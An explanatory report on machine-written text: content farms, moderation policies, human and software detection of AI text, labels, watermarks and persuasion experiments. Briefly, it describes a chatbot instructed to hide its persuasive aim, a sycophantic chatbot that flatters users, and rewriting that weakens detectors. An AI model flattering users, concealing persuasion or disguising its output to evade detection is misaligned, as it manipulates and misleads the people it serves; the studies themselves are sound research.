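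Most mass-produced machine text has a commercial purpose. NewsGuard counts unreliable news sites that publish mostly AI text with little human oversight. Its count, which includes only sites its staff happened to find, rose from 49 in May 2023 to more than 2,000 by October 2025. He and Govindan surveyed Common Crawl and estimated that about a fifth of recent English-language sites are made mostly of machine text. They also studied how such sites make money.

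He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of the machine-written sites, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Many belong to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that used a model to write their pages. Others depend on advertising. The machine-written sites use Google's AdSense more often than other sites do (16.9% against 12.1%) and include requests for subscriptions or donations less often (3.1% against 8.6%). He and Govindan infer that the owners want a single visit from each person and don't expect anyone to come back.

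If a page earns $2 for every thousand views, a freelancer's article at $50 needs 25,000 views to pay for itself, while a generated one that costs a cent needs five. A site owner can therefore afford to publish a page for almost any search query. The largest group that He and Govindan found consists of 18 sites under one AdSense account, each on a narrow subject such as eggs, with more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

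Some sites earn money without showing visitors advertisements. Another 32 sites, all built from the same code, publish general articles on subjects such as jewellery and science. They contain links to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to sites that want to rank higher in search results. Search engines treat links as a sign that people find a page useful, so these sites make search results worse even for people who never visit them.

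New owners can also take over an old site's reputation. CGS.org once belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later carried generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com, once an unused address, now gives advice on injuries.

He and Govindan didn't check whether any of this text was true, so the harm they document is mostly clutter. Bing did little to filter it out, ranking the typical machine-written site 12th in its results and the typical other site 11th. A bland but accurate page about eggs wastes a minute of a reader's time, but bad advice about an injury could do much more harm to someone who follows it.

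### Minutes to write, minutes to check

Faster writing does not make checking faster, and the 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues gives realistic numbers for a rough estimate of the gap. A typical conversation contained about 1,900 words from the model and 37 checkable claims. At the debaters' speed, a person would take almost an hour to write 1,900 words. The table assumes that a model writes about 30 words a second. The hurried fact-checkers in the study by Dolezal and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per claim.

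| Author | Time to write 1,900 words | Time to check 37 claims |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 56 minutes | 62 minutes |
| A language model | About 1 minute | 62 minutes |

When people wrote everything, one checker could roughly keep up with one writer. But a single program running all day could produce 1,440 texts, and checking them would take 186 people a full eight-hour day.

Nobody checks every claim. Readers ignore most texts, and editors reject many at a glance. Models can also do some of the checking. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims, which would have taken people about 13,000 hours at 100 seconds each. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is enough to measure averages, but an editor deciding whether to accept a particular claim needs more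 certainty.

Within a week of ChatGPT's release, users had pasted thousands of generated answers into Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They wanted to build up their reputation on the site. Many of the answers were wrong but looked right, and only someone who knew the subject and read carefully could tell. On 5 December 2022 the volunteer moderators banned such answers because they could no longer keep up.

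The ban was hard to enforce. In May 2023 the company that owns the site restricted moderators from removing answers merely because they seemed machine-written, fearing that moderators were punishing innocent users. Many moderators went on strike in June, and in August the two sides agreed on what evidence would justify removing an answer.

Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete an article immediately, without the usual week of discussion, if it shows plain signs that nobody reviewed a model's output. These signs include references to works that don't exist and sentences in which the model addresses its user. An administrator can spot a sentence like that in seconds, whereas checking every claim might take an afternoon.

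In March 2026 the English Wikipedia went further and prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles. They may still use one for basic corrections to their own writing and for help with translation, if they check the result. The policy is thus meant to keep the software from supplying claims, and it returns the work of checking to the person who wants to publish. But it works only on careless or honest users, because someone who removes the obvious signs of machine writing can still leave other volunteers to find the false claims.

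### Polish as a sign of care

Readers used to save time by treating good writing as a sign of care. A detailed, well-organised letter took an hour or more to write, so its author probably cared about the subject and had thought about it. That inference depends on careless people not taking the time to write such letters.

Suppose that half of the people who write to a council are careful, and that 80% of careful writers and 10% of careless ones send a polished letter. A polished letter then has an 89% chance of coming from a careful writer (0.40 out of 0.45). If 80% of careless writers also send polished letters because they can use a language model, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for a letter picked at random, so polish no longer helps the council decide which letters to read closely.

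When polished text is everywhere, people can no longer judge writing by its polish, even if all of it is honest. Schroeder and colleagues expect both readers and the software that ranks posts to rely instead on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would favour celebrities and established politicians over an unknown person with something worthwhile to say. It could also help newspapers with a reputation for accuracy, which would be a gain.

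### Who benefits

Judging text by its polish was never fair, because it favoured people educated in the right language. The study by Röttger and colleagues suggested that language models can remove much of the disadvantage of writing in a second language. Schroeder and colleagues are among the most worried, but they accept that openly disclosed AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency take part in public life. DC Weekly's operators, however, used the same ability to turn Russian state media into English.

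Persuasion can serve good ends too. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser from a company that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. Small charities that can't hire professional fundraisers could afford the model. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the effect had vanished, so charities using the model would have to keep asking.

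The plumber with a generated website also benefits, as do customers who need the phone number. Some of the sites in He and Govindan's survey, such as one-person blogs about bird care or the rules of board games, have no visible way of making money. A blanket rule against machine text would affect these people as well as the owner of 290,000 posts. Wikipedia's exception for basic corrections is more precise because it lets a writer with imperfect English use a machine to fix the grammar but not to do the research.

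## Whether knowing about machine text protects readers

Knowing that machine text exists does little by itself to protect readers. An argument is usually just as persuasive when people are told that a program wrote it. Some people who often write with language models can recognise machine text very reliably, but recognising it is a different skill from judging whether it is true.

Zhang claims that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, but this could refer to several kinds of familiarity. Someone reading a generated article about vitamin D might know that programs write such articles without suspecting this one, or might recognise the style at once and still believe the wrong dose it gives.

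### Recognising machine text

Early studies found that untrained readers could hardly tell machine text from human text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 Americans five short passages each (stories, local news or recipes) and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it was GPT-3. They paid most attention to spelling, grammar and style, and often cited the same feature for opposite conclusions. Another 1,170 people first received written advice, practice examples or pairs of passages to compare. The most effective training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

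*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written profiles for job applications, dating and holiday rentals. In the three main experiments, they were right between 50% and 52% of the time. Paying people for correct answers didn't improve their accuracy, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

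The generated profiles contained usable clues. When the researchers asked other people only to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, those marks distinguished generated profiles from human ones with 58.8% accuracy. People who tried to spot machine-written profiles did worse because they also relied on false clues. For example, they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of machine writing, although generated profiles had fewer of them. The researchers then selected generated profiles that matched what readers expected of a person. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

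Practice seems to matter much more than short lessons. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers read English articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half generated from the same headlines. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 56.7% of the machine articles, but they also mistook about half of the human ones for machine text and were nearly as confident as the other five. Those five, who often wrote or edited with language models, identified 92.7% of the machine articles and mistook 3.3% of the human ones, although nobody had trained them or told them their scores.

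The five frequent users judged 300 articles in all, including some that a model had paraphrased or had written to avoid the clues they relied on. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. The five noticed overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, and quotations in which every expert sounded the same. The less experienced readers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone.

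Individual members of the group were less dependable than the vote. One mistook 30% of the human articles for machine text in the set that tested Claude. Another had caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but caught only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, and none when o1-Pro was told to seem human. This reader had learned to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. The other four readers still caught most of the o1-Pro articles. Knowledge of machine style can therefore go out of date quickly, and a reader may not notice when it does.

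Five people are also too few to show how common this ability is. The researchers found one excellent reader by chance, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They paid all five to read closely and explain each verdict in a paragraph, which hardly anyone does with a web page.

### Newer studies

In most studies from 2025 and 2026, ordinary readers did poorly at identifying machine-generated text, although some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices. Of the 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than chance. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers, ignoring how many texts each one judged. As a result, two admissions assessors who identified generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy did not count as clearly better than chance.

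In one of the two clear successes, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a story 66% of the time. The other was a conversation experiment with only 21 women. Those who knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. This gives Zhang some support, since simply knowing this seems to have helped. However, a person in a conversation can ask test questions, which the reader of an article can't do.

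Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude without qualification in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. About 98% of their news items were machine-written, which leaves very few human ones for comparison, and none of the models was newer than GPT-4o. Their figures also conflict, because they report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each, but also that everyone made at least five.

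Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, used newer models and a more common situation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Google's Gemma 3 revise LinkedIn posts that people had written before 2020. Each of 214 participants judged one original and three revised posts. Participants were right 49% of the time, or 56.5% excluding "don't know" answers, and they spotted 43% of the revised posts. When unsure, they tended to assume that a person had written the text.

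None of these studies looked separately at people who write with language models every day, so they don't contradict the result from the freelancers. Even recent models' prose still has features that distinguish it from human writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that software can identify it with very few mistakes, although that doesn't mean a person could.

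People may be able to learn faster than the early experiments suggested. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes a test in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and picked the one a person had written. Those who were told the right answer after each pair improved significantly, and their confidence came to match their ability more closely. Many had mistakenly expected machine text to be stiff and hard to read. Comparing two texts is easier than judging one alone, which may be why feedback worked here but not in Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman's experiments.

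Some readers already post Amazon reviews accusing books of being machine-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines these reviews but does not settle whether the reviewers recognised machine text or guessed.

### Discernment

A reader who correctly guesses who wrote a text may still not know whether it is true. Discernment is the ability to believe true claims more than false ones, which differs from doubting everything. One simple measure of it is the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe.

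Suppose Anna and Ben each see 100 headlines, 90 true and 10 false, and each believes 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. After they both take a course on machine text, Anna becomes more doubtful of all headlines, while Ben becomes more doubtful only of the false ones.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the course | 63 of 90 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 30 points |
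| Anna, afterwards | 45 of 90 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 points |
| Ben, afterwards | 63 of 90 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 50 points |

An experiment that used only false headlines would give Anna and Ben the same score. But Anna has avoided two falsehoods and rejected 18 more truths. This is a poor trade for most people, because they see far more reliable news than misinformation.

People can judge truth without knowing who wrote a text. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) judged both the origin and the truth of machine-written items. For the true items, they were right about the origin 44.6% of the time and about the truth 65.8% of the time. For the false items, they were right about the origin 58.6% of the time and about the truth 75.1% of the time.

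Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, had 99 Polish students each read one of three AI-generated conversations about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, and two contained pseudoscience, such as the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain". On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the credibility of the accurate version at 5.30 on average and the other two at 3.73 and 3.36. Students who more readily admitted that their views on health might be wrong tended to find the pseudoscience less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but they were no more doubtful of the accurate version (−0.04). They were also no better at telling that an AI was involved. These correlations are imprecise because only 33 students read each conversation.

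One of the instructions Joos and colleagues gave the model in the LinkedIn experiment was to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy and transparent, although the model had made up the addition and the post's author had never checked it.

### What labels do

A label tells readers outright that a text is machine-generated, so experiments with labels show how much recognizing such text would help them. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines, half true and half false, in either the original wording or a version by ChatGPT. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

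Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling it as false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had about the same effect on true and false headlines, and it also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that were mislabelled as AI-generated. The label therefore made readers slightly more sceptical but did little to help them tell true headlines from false ones.

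The second experiment showed why. The label had no significant effect when participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved the style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings by a similar amount whether participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything or read no explanation. People evidently assume an unexplained label means AI did everything, so it could unfairly harm a writer who used AI only to fix the grammar.

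Altay and Gilardi found no sign that the labels changed belief in unlabelled headlines or trust in the news generally. Labels on images may have a different effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labelling generated images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images.

Labels have even less effect on full arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it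 changed the messages' effect by only about a tenth of a point compared with no label. The margin of error rules out a difference larger than about two points.

Readers may judge a headline partly by its author because it gives no reasons, whereas an argument does. But studies of arguments do not all agree. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they attributed to a human expert. Gallegos and colleagues also chose unfamiliar policies and corrected the messages' factual errors, so their result does not show how a label affects belief in a false message.

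### Knowing what the text is for

Knowing the purpose of a text protects people more than knowing its origin. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot, a version of GPT-5.6, that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label, before and during the chat, saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to take a given side, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide that it was trying to persuade.

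| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Even without the label, at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI, so it gave them no new information. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% later thought they had seen one. People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

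The researchers did not test whether people rejected the chatbot's false claims more than its true ones, so some of the resistance may have been general doubt about whatever the chatbot said. The notice also works only if the campaign is honest about its aims, and the operators of DC Weekly would not have been honest about theirs.

Warnings about a chatbot's character seem to do less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot, which flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A notice that only identified the chatbot as AI had no effect. Notices that explained the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but barely changed how much its advice influenced them. Perhaps people see a clearer reason to resist a hidden political campaign than a program that agrees with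 them.

### Teaching people to judge

Media-literacy lessons try to improve discernment directly by teaching people to check sources and compare accounts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reviews a trial of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' discernment by 26.5% but had no effect among people who rarely used social media. According to the review, the gain did not last, but Andrew Guess and colleagues, who published the trial in 2020, could still measure it several weeks later in the United States, though not in India. They also found that the tips lowered belief in mainstream headlines, and that discernment improved only because belief in false headlines fell further.

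According to the same review, searching online to check a false story, as people are often advised to do, can make them more likely to believe it. One possible reason is that searching for the story's own wording turns up other sites that repeat it, and language models have made such copies easier to produce.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), discussing news items with a chatbot reduced people's belief in misinformation, but they gained no lasting skill at judging news themselves. One participant first thought a true report about elections in Kyrgyzstan was fake, then became certain it was real after the chatbot explained the country's political system.

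Training that focuses on recognising fakes can also increase doubt about genuine material. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which information about deepfake videos made people more likely to think any video was fake. The intelligence analysts, however, also became better at identifying real pictures after a short lesson from experts on the flaws in generated images. But a fluent false sentence may look exactly like a true one, without the visible mistakes that generated images often contain.

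### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of fakes also makes it easier for liars to dismiss true evidence as fake, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. If a newspaper prints a mayor's real emails asking for a bribe, the mayor can say that a language model wrote them. This excuse would have sounded absurd in 2015, but it becomes more believable as more people learn what language models can do.

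Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether false denials help politicians in *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the *American Political Science Review*. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and read invented responses from the politicians involved. Some responses played on how hard it is to know what is true, while others rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence.

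The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video. Anyone can invent a written report, so readers have to trust whoever published it, whereas people still treated video as evidence in itself. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing generated video became widely available, so video may no longer give the same protection. The denials didn't reduce trust in the media generally. They were also not specifically about language models, so the experiments don't measure how much awareness of AI adds to their effect.

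Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the immediate danger of machine text may lie more in people discounting everything they read online than in a rise in falsehoods. They did not measure whether people do this.

### The Photoshop analogy again

Zhang's essay in The Gradient illustrates the value of awareness with a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, which few people who know about photo editing would believe is real. That part of his argument is sound, because people became less ready to treat photographs as proof that something had happened when they learned how easily photographs could be altered.

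Readers already knew that people can write lies, so they learn much less from hearing that machines can too than they did from hearing about Photoshop. Knowing about machine text could still stop them from treating polished writing as a sign of care, or hundreds of differently worded comments as hundreds of separate opinions. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

The freelancers' results support Zhang's argument that open release spreads awareness, since the five best readers apparently learned to recognise machine text by using language models. But chatbots are now in wide use, and most studies still find that ordinary readers recognise machine text poorly, so casual use evidently teaches less than editing chatbot prose professionally.

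The experiments on persuasion fit his claim least well. Almost everyone who talked to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot knew it was a machine, but it still changed their opinions. Showing people a card with the chatbot's instructions halved its influence, but they learned from the card about one particular campaign rather than about the technology.

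## How detectors recognise machine text, and how often they err

The best current detectors nearly always identify whether a person or a language model wrote an English passage of a few hundred words, if only one of them wrote it. They do worse on very short texts and on other languages, and they often give conflicting results for text that a person wrote and a model then edited. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is, while others learn to distinguish human from machine text using labelled examples. A watermark detector looks for a statistical pattern that the generator added on purpose.

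### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its text tends to be unsurprising to other language models. Perplexity measures this. A detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability p that the model gave to each word before seeing it. For a text of L words (strictly, words or word fragments):

log perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_L)

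Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. If the last word were a strange one with a probability of 1/2048, the perplexity would rise to 16.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that shows readers this predictability. For each word in a text, GLTR uses a small version of GPT-2 to rank all the words that could have appeared in its place. It colours the actual word green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. In "My trip to the beach was cut short by bad weather", the last word would probably be green, while "fruit" in its place would probably be red or purple.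 Text from the full GPT-2 was mostly green and yellow. Human writers used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as GPT-2 did.

Gehrmann and his colleagues tested the tool on 35 students, who had 90 seconds to decide which of five texts were real. The students were right 54.2% of the time without the colours and 72.3% with them. All of them saw the uncoloured texts first and then had a short tutorial, so practice may account for some of the gain.

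GLTR was less useful for detecting text from models other than GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019) describes how the researcher Janelle Shane gave GLTR passages from models trained on Amazon reviews and on biographies of Dungeons & Dragons characters. GPT-2 did not predict many of the words, so the passages looked human-written.

Another problem is that a detector has only the text, not the request that produced it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a few sentences that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The wording is predictable given the request, but without it "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an unlikely pair, and the passage has a higher perplexity than most human writing.

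Their detector, Binoculars, allows for this by working out how much surprise to expect from a machine writing in the same context. It uses two closely related models. At each position both models predict the next word, and the program calculates how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. The average over the whole text is the log cross-perplexity, and the detector's score is a ratio:

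score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The capybara passage had a log perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity was about 3.0. The subject was odd enough that surprising wording was to be expected, but the actual words were less surprising than expected. Human writing scores about 1 on average, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine text.

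In tests on news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of human ones, without having been trained on ChatGPT's output. But it gave the United States Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because the text appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict nearly every word. It flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. The score therefore measures how closely a text resembles a language model's output, which usually but not always indicates who wrote it.

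### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns to recognise machine text from examples, without needing a formula for what makes text machine-like. Its developers take an existing language model, show it many texts labelled "human" or "machine", and adjust its parameters until it scores the machine texts high and the human ones low. The classifier then scores new texts and labels any above a chosen threshold as machine-written.

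Grover, the news generator by Zellers and colleagues, was also an early detector of this kind. In their tests, it was right about its own articles 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors. OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector from RoBERTa, a model designed for analysing text, and trained it to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. The detector caught about 95% of texts from the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI considered too few to rely on the detector alone.

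The detector trained on GPT-2 text no longer works. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested the smaller of its two versions on text from 2025 models and on human writing from before 2020. With the threshold set at the midpoint of its scale, it flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-written. Its training on GPT-2 text did not carry over to newer models, or even to other kinds of human writing.

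Commercial companies therefore keep retraining their classifiers. Russell and colleagues mention in their study of freelancers that Pangram uses "hard negative mining", which means finding human texts that the classifier gets wrong and training it again with more examples like them. The program divides each submitted document into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into an overall label. In May 2026 Pangram told customers that its software had been mistaking some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing, and released an update to fix this. Trained detectors may thus be less accurate for a few weeks after each important new model is released.

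GPTZero is harder to classify. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as relying on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text, while Russell and colleagues describe it as a sentence-by-sentence classifier. The company does not publish its code, and the method may have changed between the two studies.

### Estimating how much a model edited

The labels "human" and "machine" do not fit a text that a person drafted and a model polished, so developers have also trained classifiers on edited texts. The best known, EditLens, places each text on a scale from human through AI-edited to fully generated. Recent versions of Pangram use this method.

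Light editing by AI leaves traces that software can learn to recognise. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), AI-edited texts contained "notably" 27 times as often as human ones and "consequently" about 21 times. General measures of style did not detect these words, but a classifier that takes the text itself as input can use them.

*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's scale, on which scores up to 0.25 mean human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and 0.75 or more AI. The open version of EditLens has its boundaries at 0.16 and 0.63, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it comes from. The score is also not the percentage of words that a model wrote, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns against reading a detector's percentage as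 a measured share of AI text.

*MixDetect* (2026) shows why a single number can mislead. It scores every word, then multiplies scope, the share of the text that a model edited, by intensity, how heavily it edited those parts. The overall score is 0.1 whether a model lightly edits half of an essay (0.5 × 0.2) or completely rewrites a tenth of it (0.1 × 1.0). An editor looking for invented claims would worry much more about the second case. MixDetect's overall scores agree closely with those of EditLens (correlations of 0.91 and 0.94), but both programs could be making the same mistakes.

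### Watermarks

Unlike the accidental traces that the methods above look for, a watermark is added deliberately. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known form, the green list.

Before the model writes each word, a program combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the probability of every green word. The lists change at each step, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words without the language model.

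If a text has T words, g of them are green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word text contains 130 green words. Chance would give about 100, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain as many green words. With the same proportion of green words in a 40-word comment (26 of 40), z is only 1.9, and about one in 25 unmarked comments would score at least as high.

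This gives watermarks an advantage over other detectors, because their false positive rate can be calculated rather than estimated from a sample of human texts, which may differ from the text being tested. The calculation assumes that each word is drawn independently, so a text that repeats phrases can give a misleading result. A watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words. For example, after "The capital of France is", the model will write "Paris" whichever list that word is on.

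Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, marks text through the model's choice of words. The model draws several candidates for the next word from its own predictions and chooses between them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the preceding words give every candidate a random score, and the higher score wins. The chosen words therefore score higher on average than chance would produce, so a detector with the key can recognise marked text by averaging the scores over the whole text. Google added the watermark to its chatbot Gemini and found no significant difference in quality when it compared users' ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked answers.

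Columbia Journalism Review reports that Anthropic's Claude now also adds a watermark to its text. Each watermark identifies only the models that carry it, and only someone with the right key or access to the company's checking tool can look for it. Hans and colleagues point out that watermarking requires full control over the generator. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that a particular company's model produced the text, but a negative result does not show that a person wrote it.

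### Tests on text with a single author

The most detailed independent comparison is by Jabarian and Imas, two University of Chicago economists who declared no financial interest in any detector. They collected 1,992 human passages of six types and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write matching passages. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of human passages the tool wrongly flagged. The second is the share of machine passages it missed, averaged over the four models.

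| Type of text | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.4% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% |
| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 2.4% | 0% / 0.7% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
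| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% |

These figures make the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same passages for each tool and type of text. A user doesn't know the best threshold in advance. With a threshold of 0.5 for everything, Originality.ai missed 16% of GPT-4.1's passages and 37% of Claude Opus 4's, while Pangram and GPTZero still missed less than 3% of any model's passages.

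Users who can't tolerate many false alarms may want to set a limit on them first. When the researchers allowed at most 0.5% of human texts to be flagged, Pangram missed no more than 0.4% of any model's passages, Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero had given the 0.7% of human passages it misclassified such high scores that no threshold could exclude them without also excluding all the machine text, so a very high score was no more reliable than a moderately high one.

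Detectors make more errors on passages of under 50 words. GPTZero missed 12% of Claude Opus 4's very short Amazon reviews, while Pangram missed 1.5%. On very short news passages by the same model, GPTZero missed 44% and Pangram 22%, but these percentages seem to represent four and two misses out of nine. Originality.ai rejected some of the short passages without scoring them.

Newer models have not made plain machine text much harder to detect. In June 2026 Epoch AI tested the same three companies' detectors on 297 passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each about 500 words and written from a simple request. Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. On 495 human passages from before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Allaham and Diakopoulos also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero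 on 200 older human texts and a set of recent machine texts.

A detector that makes no errors in a sample can still have an error rate above zero. Even if all 495 passages were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. The passages came from only 99 authors, so the uncertainty is greater.

Jabarian and Imas also found, as did Epoch AI, that rewriting or disguising machine text can weaken detection, by amounts that vary widely between tools and types of text. Scores on unaltered text show how well a detector works when nobody is trying to avoid it.

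### Companies' own figures

Pangram's published error rates are even lower than those from independent tests. Masrour and colleagues report that version 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of 62,971 academic texts and 0.49% of 12,769 poems. They also list formats that cause more false alarms, including bullet points, instructions, reference lists and anything written from a template. Web pages contain a lot of this material, which may explain why Visokay and colleagues' survey found that the open version of Pangram made so many mistakes on old pages. The errors tended to cluster on the same websites, which would fit with site templates causing them.

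The company behind Pangram 4 reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of machine texts (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*). It also reports an AUROC of 0.9916. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures can't all describe the same test, because a detector with error rates that low would score at least 99.6% of machine texts higher than practically every human text, giving it an AUROC above 0.996.

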